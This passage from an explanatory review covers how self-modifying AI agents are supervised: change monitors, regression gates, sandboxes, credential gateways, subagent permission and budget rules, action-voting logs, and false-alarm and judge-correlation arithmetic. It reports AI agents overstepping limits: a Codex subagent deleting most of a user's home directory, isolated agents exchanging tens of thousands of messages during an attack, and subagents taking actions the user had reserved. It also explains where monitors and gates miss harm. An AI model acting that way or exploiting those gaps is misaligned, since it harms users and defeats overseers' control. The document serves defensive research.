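1. It adds a node for the new state and keeps the nodes for older versions as history.
2. It uses the record of how the update came about to find related states, and collects everything within three steps of them on the map.
3. It proposes links between the new state and these neighbours, based on the patterns of existing links.
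4. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, discards implausible proposals. The rest become "predicted" links.
5. While the agent works, the monitor tracks which states have come into play in the current decision. Once every state in a link has done so, a safety check examines the agent's next action before it takes effect and blocks it if it is unsafe.

If the agent uses a predicted combination, the link becomes "observed", whether or not the action was safe. The monitor still checks an observed combination each time the agent uses it, because the next request may be different. In the outage agent's case, a link might join the contractor's entry, the instruction to attach logs and the new log reader. An email to the contractor with log lines from that reader would use all three, so the monitor would check it before the mail program sent it. A diagnosis for an engineer would not trigger this check.

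The monitor examines every combination of changes that has a link, but only those. If the small model had discarded the proposed link among the three changes, the email would have gone out without this check.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with the two gates described earlier (Safety Harness Evolution and HarnessLens) and with exhaustive checking, which checks every action. The table shows total failures across all three benchmarks, and the other columns give the range across them.

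| Safeguard | Failures left, out of 43 | Eligible cases in which the agent did the task | Test runs per update | Actions checked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive checking | 1 | 45.5–62.8% | Not given | 100% | 80.5–139.5 seconds |
| Safety Harness Evolution | 12 | 45.5–61.1% | 260–1,200 | Not given | 77.1–137.8 seconds |
| HarnessLens | 14 | 36.4–52.9% | 114–320 | Not given | 17.4–33.8 seconds |
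| Hypergraph | 3 | 54.5–63.3% | 82–185 | 20.1–33.6% | 19.8–32.5 seconds |

The hypergraph did nearly as well as exhaustive checking and added about a quarter as much time. The two gates left more failures, partly because they run before an update takes effect and can catch only what their test tasks trigger. On AgentDojo, searching for neighbours four steps away instead of three raised the share of actions checked from 33.6% to 47.6% but left the same two failures.

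These results are hard to apply to other agents for two reasons. The safety check used the same criterion that the benchmark used to define a violation, whereas an operator has to write a criterion and may get it wrong. The study also gives no completion rate for agents that had both updates but no safeguard, so it cannot show how much of the lost usefulness came from the safeguards and how much from the updates.

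If a check is fast enough to run on every action, the hypergraph is unnecessary. For example, if the shop's rule is that no customer's address may leave the company, the mail program can search every outgoing message for addresses, whatever combination of changes put them there. The hypergraph is more useful when each check is slow, as when a language model has to judge the action in context.

### Six reminders in HarnessX

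An agent can also get gradually worse as changes accumulate, even if no particular combination of them is dangerous. *HarnessX* reports this in an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to handle simulated customer-service conversations for a telecoms company. The system's regression rule, the "seesaw constraint", rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could previously solve.

In rounds two to six, the system accepted five edits that each added a reminder to the agent's instructions. The share of conversations the agent handled correctly rose from 89.5% to 100% in round four, then slipped to 94.7% by round six as later reminders began to conflict with earlier ones. In round seven, the language model that reviews edits warned that all five had been of the same type. It approved a sixth reminder anyway because its record showed no regressions and most of the system's earlier predictions had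 come true. The share handled correctly then fell 14.0 points to 80.7%.

According to *HarnessX*, the regression rule missed the build-up because of how it counts a solved task. The agent gets two attempts and needs to succeed only once. If q is its chance of success on each attempt, the chance that the task counts as solved is:

1 − (1 − q)²

Suppose one edit lowers q from 90% to 80%. The chance that the task still counts as solved falls only from 99% to 96%, so the test will usually show no change. After three more edits like it, q is 50%, but the task still counts as solved 75% of the time. The agent has become unreliable, though no single edit clearly broke the rule.

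This explains the slow build-up better than it explains why the gate accepted the sixth edit. A fall of 14 points means that some tasks went from solved to unsolved, which the rule is supposed to prevent, and the published account does not explain why the gate failed to detect this before the edit took effect. The system recovered by round nine, after it replaced the accumulated reminders with a single structural change.

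A similar decline on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistance tasks, did not reverse. With GPT-5.4 and one harness for all 103 tasks, the success rate peaked at 73.8% in round four and ended at 49.5% in round fifteen.

### Seventy rules in the Self-Healing Harness

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* reports a run in which an agent's performance declined relative to the same agent without the system, even though the gate had tested each permanent rule. The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld. Its average task score was 0.017 higher than the other agent's in the first quarter of the run, 0.009 and 0.006 higher in the next two quarters, and 0.016 lower in the last. Meanwhile, the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and the text the model read at each turn grew from 1.50 to 2.52 times the normal amount.

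The system has a second safeguard for this situation. It replays all the saved sessions with every active rule in force, and reports a failure if any score drops by 0.05 or more. Tayebati and colleagues give three reasons why it could not have detected the decline:

- The saved sessions come only from confirmed failures, but the decline appeared across the whole stream of tasks.
- The safeguard looks for a large drop in one session, whereas this was a small average loss spread over many tasks.
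- If the agent did worse because it had more rules to search through, replaying an old session may not recreate what it would retrieve during live work.

The paper suggests that the growing text may have diluted the model's attention or that some rules conflicted, but its data cannot separate these explanations. The paper also argues that the harm must come from the set as a whole because every rule passed the gate, but the gate replays at most two protected cases and could have let through rules that were harmful by themselves.

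The decline may also be partly luck. Tayebati and colleagues tracked this advantage in five runs, and only this one showed a statistically clear fall. Even if the number of rules made no difference, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing a trend this clear in at least one of five independent runs. With GPT-5.6 Terra on the same tasks, the rules grew from 10 to 47 and the advantage stayed positive in every quarter. A run on Terminal-Bench, with only ten tasks, got worse while the number of rules stayed at seven. The decline is a reason to watch the whole set of rules, but it does not show that 70 is too many.

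### Retesting the whole harness

The most direct remedy is to test all the changes together at regular intervals. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes an agent that answers questions about sports data, makes its final selection by testing the complete harness, to control interactions among edits. *SEAGym* (2026) replays every saved version of an agent on the same 80 tasks. In one version, a mistake in the code that prepares messages for the model affected many tasks that relied on those messages.

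Approval tests should compare the agent with a fixed earlier version as well as the latest one. Suppose an edit passes if it lowers the agent's score by less than 0.05. Six edits that each lower it by 0.04 would all pass if each version were compared only with the one before, though the total loss would be 0.24. Comparison with the original version would reject the second edit, because the total loss would already be 0.08. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) found that changes to the harness could make an agent lose up to 34.7% of its earlier performance, and recommends measuring what agents retain separately from what they gain. Otherwise new successes can hide the loss of old abilities.

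Rejecting a change whenever it fails a single task becomes impractical as the test set grows, because more harmless changes fail by chance. If the tests replay 100 old incidents and each has a 1% chance of such a failure, the supervisor would reject 63% of harmless changes. It can reduce these false alarms by rerunning any test that fails. Averages are better for detecting small losses spread over many tasks, but they need a lot of data. In the AppWorld run that declined, the 95% interval for the average advantage still included zero (−0.01 to +0.02) after 168 tasks with four attempts at each.

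Retesting would probably have caught the telecoms agent's reminders if the test had counted how often each attempt succeeded. It would not have caught Bob's access to the new account unless someone had thought to include a request like his.

### Limiting the size of the harness

The Self-Healing Harness set no maximum number of active rules. A limit would reduce the amount of text the agent reads and the number of possible rule combinations, but the evidence doesn't support one particular limit. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment in which agents chose the right skill about 96–98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills to choose from, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that most of the decline occurred between one skill and ten, with little change up to 30. Agents in that study mostly failed by using no skill rather than the wrong one. *When Single-Agent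 with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) predicts that similar skills cause more errors than an equal number of distinct ones. If so, ten overlapping rules about deployments could cause the outage agent to make more errors than thirty rules about different services.

A limit also requires choosing what to remove. Removing the least-used rule is simple, but the outage agent may use its rule about expired security certificates only once a year and need it badly then. In experiments on mathematics, *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that removing the least-used skills eroded what agents had learned from earlier subjects, and that merging related skills before removing any preserved more. Merging can also save a lot of space. In *SKILL-KD* (2026), one merger reduced a collection of individually correct patches to six rules totaling 522 words. But a merged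 rule is a new change, so it has to pass the gate like any other.

Another way to keep the active set small is to divide it. *HarnessX* can maintain several harnesses and send each task to the one that has done best on similar tasks. When an edit helps some tasks and harms others, the system creates a new harness with the edit and leaves the old one unchanged. On the GAIA tasks where the single harness had fallen to 49.5%, this arrangement ended at 87.4%, its highest score, and used 25% fewer tokens. The comparison uses one run of each arrangement, and the researchers measured success on the same tasks they used to develop the harnesses. For the outage agent, separate rules for payment and search failures would prevent many conflicts, but a fault that affected both services might not fit either set.

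### Retiring old rules

A supervisor can also remove rules that no longer help, even when there is room for them. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes the simplest policy, which deletes a skill after five rounds without the agent selecting it. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) describes an agent that does much the same work as the outage agent, and whose rules are corrected or deleted when later diagnoses contradict them. This test works better for rare faults, because a rule can go unused for months and still be right.

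In *Cortex*, Giampieri (2026) removes rules one at a time and runs the agent several times with and without each. The tool deletes a rule only if it has detected the agent using the rule and removing it causes no measurable loss in performance. It gave the expected verdict on six of eight items, but on only two of the four that Giampieri had planted with a known right answer. It kept one useless skill because two tasks happened to go worse without it, although the agent had never opened the skill in those runs. Chance differences are large enough to cause such mistakes, since two measurements of the same harness gave success rates 3.3 percentage points apart.

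Removing rules can create the same problem as adding them. Suppose the outage agent has two rules that both require it to check the time zone of every log. Deleting either one does no harm while the other remains, so both deletions would pass if tested separately. With both rules gone, the agent would start mixing up time zones again. The supervisor should delete one rule, retest the harness without it, and only then consider the next. It should also record what it has removed. *Selm* (2026) keeps retired skills on a list that blocks them from returning under the same name, but a permanent block would be a mistake if the supervisor had accidentally removed a useful rule.

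Retiring approved changes based on evidence is slow. In *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most removals happened because the skill library was full, and few because tests had shown a skill to be useless or harmful. The library grew past its limit because the system protected new skills until it had enough evidence to judge them.

### Periodic resets

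A reset can remove accumulated changes without anyone having to identify the harmful ones, but only if it clears the place where they are stored. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent that became less active and fell into idle loops after a few hours. Restarting its session every hour helped, but the agent kept its memory files across restarts, so the same method would have left all 70 rules of the Self-Healing Harness in place.

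Resetting an agent's rules discards what it has learned, which may be tolerable if the starting harness is good. In *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, an agent with only its starting harness named the right cause in 41.4% of cases, compared with 36.1% for an agent without a harness. It could then gather new experience. But a reset is also a change, and it can cause faults. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) notes that researchers rarely measure how clearing or compressing an agent's memory affects its reliability, and cites a deployed agent that silently got worse after its memory was compressed.

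Resetting the harness on a fixed schedule would sometimes discard useful rules and sometimes come too late. In the Self-Healing Harness experiment, the decline showed only in comparison with an agent that had no rules, which suggests using a similar comparison to decide when to reset. An operator could run the outage agent's starting harness alongside the current one on every tenth incident and compare both diagnoses with the true cause. These extra runs would add about 10% to the cost of the model. If the starting harness did as well as the current one over a few hundred comparisons, the supervisor could return to it and make each old rule pass the gate again.

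## How are new tools, memories and subagents kept within limits?

Every gate and monitor described so far lets some mistakes through, and resetting the outage agent removes a bad rule only after the agent has used it. Containment limits the damage by restricting what any version of the agent can reach. The outage agent's account can only read the shop's services, so the agent cannot delete an order database. This limit holds without anyone having to judge the agent's rules, whether it runs its starting harness or one with 70 new rules.

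The system has to enforce a limit of this kind, because a request in the agent's prompt is not enough. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an accident from July 2026 in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the accident to an agent with access to the whole file system, which the user's request had not authorised. Only the wording of the request confined the work to one folder. If the subagent's account had been able to write only to that folder, the operating system would have refused to delete anything else.

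Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that telling a model to ask before deleting anything is not equivalent to an approval step in a separate program, because the model can ignore the instruction. A self-modifying agent may also lose the instruction when it shortens its own input.

### Sandboxes, credentials and caps

The outage agent writes and runs its own programs, so its sandbox has to limit programs that nobody has seen yet. Suppose the sandbox lets these programs write only to the agent's workspace and connect only to a gateway, a small program outside the agent's reach. The gateway forwards requests to the log store, the deployment database, the model's provider and the mail program, and refuses all others.

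The gateway also holds the passwords. To read the checkout logs, the agent sends a request without a password. The gateway checks that the request only reads data, adds the password, and returns the logs. The agent never receives the password, so it can't copy it into a note or diagnosis. A new tool needs no separate arrangement because it runs in the same sandbox and must use the same gateway.

Kasnesis and colleagues offer a sandbox like this in Wactorz, and it is a firmer limit than the system's check on generated code. The sandbox holds none of the main computer's credentials and can connect only to the program that carries messages between agents. If generated code needs a software package that is not on an approved list, the installation waits for the operator. The main computer also keeps its own copy of each agent's program. When an agent moves back from another computer, it restarts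 from that copy rather than from code the other computer returns.

Caps on money, time and computation work best when enforced by the part of the system that controls the resource. The gateway can refuse a model call that would exceed the budget, the operating system can cap memory and the number of processes, and the supervisor's clock can end an investigation after 30 minutes. Together, these caps would stop the runaway search for destroyed logs described earlier, even if no monitor had recognised the problem. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) cites a collection of 63 budget overruns in production systems, although that count doesn't show how common overruns are.

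Operators also need to test whether a sandbox isolates its agents as intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). A supervisor should therefore monitor the traffic from its sandboxes and cap the total that all agents can spend, because a separate cap on each agent does not limit what a group can do.

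### Forbidden tools from permitted parts

Suppose the outage agent already has two tools it needs. One reads the checkout logs, which contain customers' email addresses, and the other files fault reports with the company that supplies the shop's database software. To save a step, the agent writes a new tool that finds the log lines around an error and attaches them to a report. The log store permits the reading and the gateway permits the report, but the new tool sends customers' email addresses to an outside company. The previous section described approved updates that are unsafe only in combination. Here the agent could cause the same leak without any update, by calling its two existing tools in turn.

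Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain, prevents such leaks by keeping track of what the agent has already done in a session. It describes the agent's authority as:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the pairs of actions that must not both occur in one session. Before each action, a program outside the model checks that the action is in A and would not complete a pair in X. Suppose X contains the pair "read customer data" and "send outside the company". Once a tool has read logs containing customer data, the system blocks the agent from sending a report outside the company. If the agent sends the report first, the system blocks the tool from reading the logs.

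The system has to know what type of action each tool performs, but a tool the agent has just written won't have been classified. The outage agent's supervisor can avoid this by classifying requests at the gateway instead of tools. The new tool produces one request to read customer data and one to send a report, just as the two old tools would.

Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can complete a prohibited combination if X lists every such combination and the system decides on one action at a time. The first condition is hard to meet because someone has to foresee the dangerous pairs. The rule also blocks harmless work. After reading the checkout logs, the agent could not send a report until the session ended, even if the report contained no log lines. The shop could block less harmless work by offering a second version of the logs with the addresses removed and treating reading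 that version as a different type of action.

To test the system rather than the model's caution, Muruaga inserted harmful tool calls directly into the agents' runs. In the AgentDojo benchmark's four settings, the success rate of data leaks fell from 75–100% to zero. The check took less than a quarter of a millisecond for 99% of requests. The system was less effective at preventing actions that are harmful by themselves. It compares each of these actions with a task description the user supplies in advance, which reduced the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and of manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. All these tests use known attacks, so they don't show how many accidental leaks an operator's list would miss.

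### Where a memory came from

A false note can mislead an agent even when the agent stays within its permissions. If the outage agent has wrongly noted that a database is only a backup, it may dismiss that database's errors even when they explain an outage. Deleting the note may not be enough, because the agent may have written other notes that rely on it.

The supervisor can trace such errors if the program that stores the notes records who wrote each one, when, during which incident, and which older notes the model had in its input at the time. The agent should not fill in these details itself, since it could mistake its own guess for something an engineer said. If the false note came from a mislabelled chart in one incident, the supervisor could list everything the agent wrote during that incident and every later note written while the false one was in the model's input.

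This list would also contain many sound notes, because a note can be in the model's input without affecting its output. If the storage program keeps earlier versions, as Exo's does, the supervisor can restore any note that the agent changed under the false note's influence.

Different kinds of memory also need different write paths, the routes by which a change reaches storage. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *EvoAgent*, describe an assistant for foreign trade that can improve only three things, each with its own path:

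| What changes | Who can write it | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| User's profile | The agent or a separate reviewing agent | Immediately if the user stated the fact, otherwise after the user confirms it |
| Long-term memory | The agent at the user's request, or the reviewing agent | Immediately |
| Skills | No agent, since agents can only propose changes | After the user confirms the proposal |

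The server stores each proposed skill and shows the user every file it would write. The user's confirmation applies to that stored copy, so the agent can't alter the proposal after the user has read it. The server refuses an update if the skill has changed since the proposal, and keeps one earlier version so the user can undo a change. A skill can make existing tools available to the agent, but it cannot add code for a new one.

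In the first open-source release, only the user interface required confirmation. Zhang and colleagues later moved this requirement to the server, and 55 automated tests now check the procedure. The researchers did not measure how the procedure affects the assistant's work, and their performance results come from an earlier version.

The outage agent could use similar paths. Engineers' statements would go into a file that the agent can read but not change, the agent would write its own notes directly, and each new skill would go through the admission gate. A false note could still take effect immediately, so the origin of each note needs to be recorded.

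### What a subagent inherits

An agent could escape its own limits by starting a subagent with wider ones. Two rules prevent this, and *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states both. A child's permissions, P, must be a subset of its parent's, and the budgets, B, of all the children together must not exceed what the parent has left:

P(child) ⊆ P(parent)

B(child 1) + B(child 2) + … ≤ remaining budget of the parent

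Suppose the supervisor gives the outage agent $12 for an incident. The agent spends $2 and starts three log readers with $3 each, which leaves $1 for writing the diagnosis. The supervisor would refuse a fourth reader with $3. The checkout reader spends $0.50 of its own budget and starts two subagents with $1 each. The supervisor records all of them in a registry:

| Agent | Started for | May read | Budget | Permissions expire |
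|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage agent | The supervisor | All service logs and the deployment database | $12 | 14:30 |
| Checkout reader | Outage agent | Checkout logs | $3 | 14:20 |
| Payment reader | Outage agent | Payment logs | $3 | 14:20 |
| Search reader | Outage agent | Search logs | $3 | 14:20 |
| Error reader | Checkout reader | Error lines in the checkout logs | $1 | 14:15 |
| Timing reader | Checkout reader | Response times in the checkout logs | $1 | 14:15 |

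If the checkout reader asked for a subagent that could read the payment logs, the supervisor would refuse, because the checkout reader does not have that permission to pass on. The outage agent would have to start that subagent itself. *DelegateGuard* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the system refuses to let a subagent send data to an outside address that its parent cannot use. The system does this before the subagent receives any work. When a subagent needs more permissions than its parent has, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires a new grant from an independent authority. In *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, such requests always go to a person, and a parent agent cannot approve them.

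The budget rule keeps the whole family of agents within the first $12, however many levels it has. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this from the bottom up. A subagent without children spends at most its own budget. If T is the total that an agent and all its descendants spend, and c is the agent's own spending, then for any parent:

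T(parent) = c(parent) + sum of T(children) ≤ c(parent) + sum of B(children) ≤ B(parent)

The same step applies at each level up to the outage agent. Retries come out of the same budget, so repeated failures cannot raise the total. The rule can also limit how many subagents exist. If each must keep at least $0.50 for its own use, the outage agent's remaining $10 could support at most 20 at once.

The proof assumes that the accounts are correct, but two common situations can make them wrong. First, if two requests for $6 arrive together when $10 is left, a poorly written program might check the balance for both before subtracting either, and so commit $12. Checking and subtracting must therefore be a single, uninterruptible step. Second, a refund can let the same money be spent twice. If a reader stops responding with $2 unspent, the supervisor might return the $2 to the outage agent, which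 gives it to a replacement. If the first reader was only slow, both may spend the same $2. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* points out that the inheritance rule does not prevent this. The supervisor should cut off the silent reader's access to the model and wait for any outstanding charges before refunding the money.

### Limits that fade as work is handed down

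Xu and colleagues measured what happens when a limit is only stated in words and agents have to pass it on. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asked for some work but reserved certain actions. For example, the user might ask for a batch of payments to be prepared but not sent. The agents had the tools to do both the requested work and the reserved actions. Nobody attacked the system or gave it misleading information.

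A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. When supervising agents divided the work among subagents, the share rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. The deeper arrangements also had more agents and more handovers, so depth alone may not explain the increase. Networks of equal agents with no central supervisor stayed below 1% but completed fewer tasks, 86.1% compared with 97.1%. Even with a strong model as the lead agent, the rate was 12.5% when it directed weaker models, compared with 0.6% when all the agents used the strong model. An operator who gave the outage agent's log readers a cheaper model could therefore make them more likely to take a reserved action.

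The researchers also tried two safeguards. One compared every pending action with the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions with all six sets of models and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. The other passed a policy from agent to agent, and the policy could only become narrower. It blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the tasks required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 percentage points.

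This second result points to a weakness in the subset rule. The rule stops a subagent from gaining permissions but does not ensure that it gets the ones it needs, and a permission lost at one level cannot be restored at the next. The outage agent's supervisor could use the rule to set an upper limit on permissions, allow only a few levels of subagents, and check consequential actions against the engineer's original request.

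### Stopping every descendant

If the outage agent crashes, its subagents may go on working and spending, and those that its children started may be unknown to it. The supervisor can find them all if it starts every subagent itself and writes the registry entry before the subagent runs. To stop the whole family, it would:

1. Mark the outage agent as stopped, and refuse any new subagents from it or its descendants.
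2. Follow the "started for" entries to find every descendant.
3. Block their requests at the gateway.
4. End their processes and check that none is still running.
5. Settle the outstanding charges and close the accounts.

The first step must come before the others because a reader could otherwise start another subagent while the supervisor was stopping its parent. The registry must also be outside the agent's adaptation scope and survive a supervisor restart.

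An agent that can write programs might also start one that calls a model in a loop, which would in effect be a subagent. The gateway can prevent this by accepting model calls only from registered subagents, each with its own key. An unregistered program might still run, but it couldn't call a model.

A subagent on another computer may be unreachable when the supervisor tries to stop it, so *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends short-lived permissions for risky work. A child agent's permissions never outlast its parent's. In the registry above, the error reader loses its access at 14:15 even if no stop command reaches it, as long as the service it uses checks the time.

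### A vote before every action

The gateway decides on requests by fixed rules, but some actions need judgement in context. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, describe a system from Meta that requires a decision on every action before it happens. Its parts communicate through a shared log, to which they can add entries but not change old ones:

1. A driver calls the model and writes the proposed action to the log.
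2. Separate voters read the proposal and write their votes. A voter may apply fixed rules or consult a language model.
3. A decider applies the voting policy and writes either "commit" or "abort".
4. If the decision is "commit", an executor carries out the action and writes the result, which the driver then gives to the model.

The log controls which kinds of entry each component can write, so the executor can write results but not votes. Only the executor runs code that a model wrote, and it has no access to the computers where the voters and decider run.

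Voters can still approve a bad action, and Balakrishnan and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. If the action damages something outside the agent, the log remains accurate. If it changes the executor, later results in the log may be false, but new actions still need votes. If it changes the voters or the decider, every later decision may be worthless, which is the outcome the separation is meant to prevent.

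The researchers tested LogAct on AgentDojo with a model from 2024. An "attack" in the table is an instruction hidden in the data the agent reads.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voters | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 seconds |
| Fixed rules | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 seconds |
| Fixed rules, with a model that can overrule a rejection | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 seconds |

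The remaining attacks needed no action, so the voters had nothing to vote on. The full arrangement took 82% longer and used 13% more tokens than the agent without voters. The increase in tokens was small because the model voter ran only when the fixed rules rejected an action.

The low attack success rate probably overstates how well the rules would work elsewhere, because Balakrishnan and colleagues had a language model write the rules after examining the tested model's runs on the same benchmark. No attacks succeeded against a newer model running without voters, and it completed 91.8% of ordinary tasks, though its developers may have trained it on similar attacks. The test also doesn't measure accidental mistakes, such as an outage agent's harmful edit to its own harness.

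The log also helps with recovery. In one demonstration, an agent was calculating a checksum, a short code for detecting changes, for each of 2,000 folders. It worked so slowly that the researchers stopped it after 1,184. A second agent read the log, checked which results existed, rewrote the slow code and processed the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds, after about half a minute of preparation. The researchers obtained this single case by repeating the task until one run was too slow. When an executor restarts after an action that would do harm if repeated, the model first proposes ways to find out what happened, and the voters consider those proposals too.

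### What containment costs

The experiments give some idea of how much useful work these limits prevent:

| Limit | Fall in completed tasks, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| LogAct, fixed rules | 31.9 |
| LogAct, fixed rules and a model voter | 3.0 |
| Agentic Principal Chain, two settings | 8.6 and 13.9 |
| MasDrift, check against the original request | 1.6 |
| MasDrift, policy that narrows at each handover | Up to 36.3 |

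The studies used different tasks, so only rows from the same study are comparable. In LogAct, both arrangements stopped the same share of attacks, but one lost ten times as much useful work as the other because it was worse at recognising harmless actions. An operator can check for this problem by replaying ordinary incidents and counting the necessary actions that a limit blocks.

Oversight can also save work. Balakrishnan and colleagues gave six agents a large body of code and had them add type annotations, which are labels that describe the data a program handles. Another agent read all their logs and passed on useful fixes and warnings about duplicated work. With its help, the group finished 17% more files in the same time and used 41% fewer tokens.

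Read-only access doesn't hinder the outage agent, because its job doesn't include repairing services. If the shop later wanted it to restart a failed service, the same limit would leave customers waiting for an engineer. EvoAgent's ban on new tool code would hinder an agent like Exo's from the start, because it relies on tools it has built to diagnose faults faster. To keep that benefit, the shop could let the outage agent write any tools inside the sandbox, while the gateway controls every request they send.

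## What happens when the supervisor is wrong, fails or needs changing?

The gateway, the monitor and the admission gate are programs too, so they can make mistakes or stop working, and their rules can go out of date when the agent's work changes. The outage agent cannot edit them, but their faults still affect what it does and which of its rules are kept.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the outage agent and its subagents together take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. The monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones.

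| Type of action | Actions a day | Alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9.5 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 99.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 109.4 |

Only about 9% of the alarms are genuine, although the monitor is right about 99% of all actions. If p is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is:

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

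Better detection hardly changes this figure. Catching every harmful action would raise it only from 8.7% to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. Without that cut, an engineer spending five minutes on each alarm would need more than nine hours a day to review them all, and ten out of eleven would be false.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way to reduce false alarms. In Claude Code, a programming agent, one of Anthropic's Claude models checks the riskier actions of another. A quick first check blocks when in doubt, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. The first check alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 6.6% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With both checks, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. At these rates, the shop would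 get 48 alarms a day with both checks instead of 859 with the first alone. The share of alarms that were genuine would rise from 1% to 17%, but about one more harmful action a day would get through.

### What human reviewers catch

People who review many harmless requests start approving them out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. The company hired 1,053 testers for a programming exercise and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

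Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. An engineer protecting a live shop might do better. But there is some outside evidence of the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that poor user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do. Experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), so they are not simply careless.

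In Anthropic's counts, inattentive reviewers also added little to an automatic check. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, six more than the check alone. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed, which are the ones the shop would most need a reviewer to catch.

Reviewers may do better with fewer, clearer decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3% of its individual requests, though a plan may also give them more to disagree with. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut requests by 84%. The outage agent's supervisor could group alarms with the same cause and describe the effect of each action, such as "sends 40 customers'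 addresses to another company". It could also occasionally add harmful test requests, which it would never carry out, to measure how many the engineers catch.

### A fault in the evaluator

A monitor that keeps making the same mistake can also teach the agent something false. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* reports such a fault in the language-model judges that score the agent's work. During development on AppWorld, the judges marked the agent down for using the harness's own read-only tools, which it was supposed to use. The judges blamed these tools in 14% of a sample of their written explanations, and the fault produced 31 unjustified scores of zero.

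The researchers then told the judges to treat the tools neutrally. The number of explanations that blamed the tools fell to about eight of 4,800 (0.17%), and only one unjustified zero remained. The judges still mentioned the tools in 2,251 explanations, so the drop did not happen just because they overlooked the tools.

An agent that loses points whenever it looks up its rules might write a rule against looking them up. Tayebati and colleagues argue that a biased score cannot by itself make a rule permanent, because the gate decides that separately. But the gate's replays use the same kinds of score, so a rule that reduced lookups could appear to improve the agent's work. Scoring replays against the true causes that the shop's engineers enter would avoid this.

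The correction could also have gone too far. A judge told to be neutral might ignore real misuse, such as an agent reading the same notice fifty times. The paper reports how far the blame fell, but not whether the judges still criticised use of the tools when that was justified. Anyone who revises a judge's instructions should test the judge on examples of both proper use and misuse.

### When judges make the same mistakes

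Adding more judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this by having language models choose the better of two answers when the right choice was known. Their main group had ten judges, made up of five small models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. A group of n judges then gives as much statistical information as this many independent ones:

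n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Stronger models were more accurate, but their errors were more alike. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies did not solve the problem, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models from Google.

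If two judges each err with probability q, the chance that both err is:

q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time (q = 8%), they would both be wrong 0.6% of the time if their errors were independent, but 4.8% of the time with a correlation of 0.56. A weaker model can be a better second judge if it makes different mistakes. The small models were wrong about a third of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the strong models. By similar arithmetic, a strong and a small judge would both be wrong about 3.6% of the time. However, they would disagree in about 35% of cases, compared with 6% for two strong judges, and someone would have to settle each disagreement.

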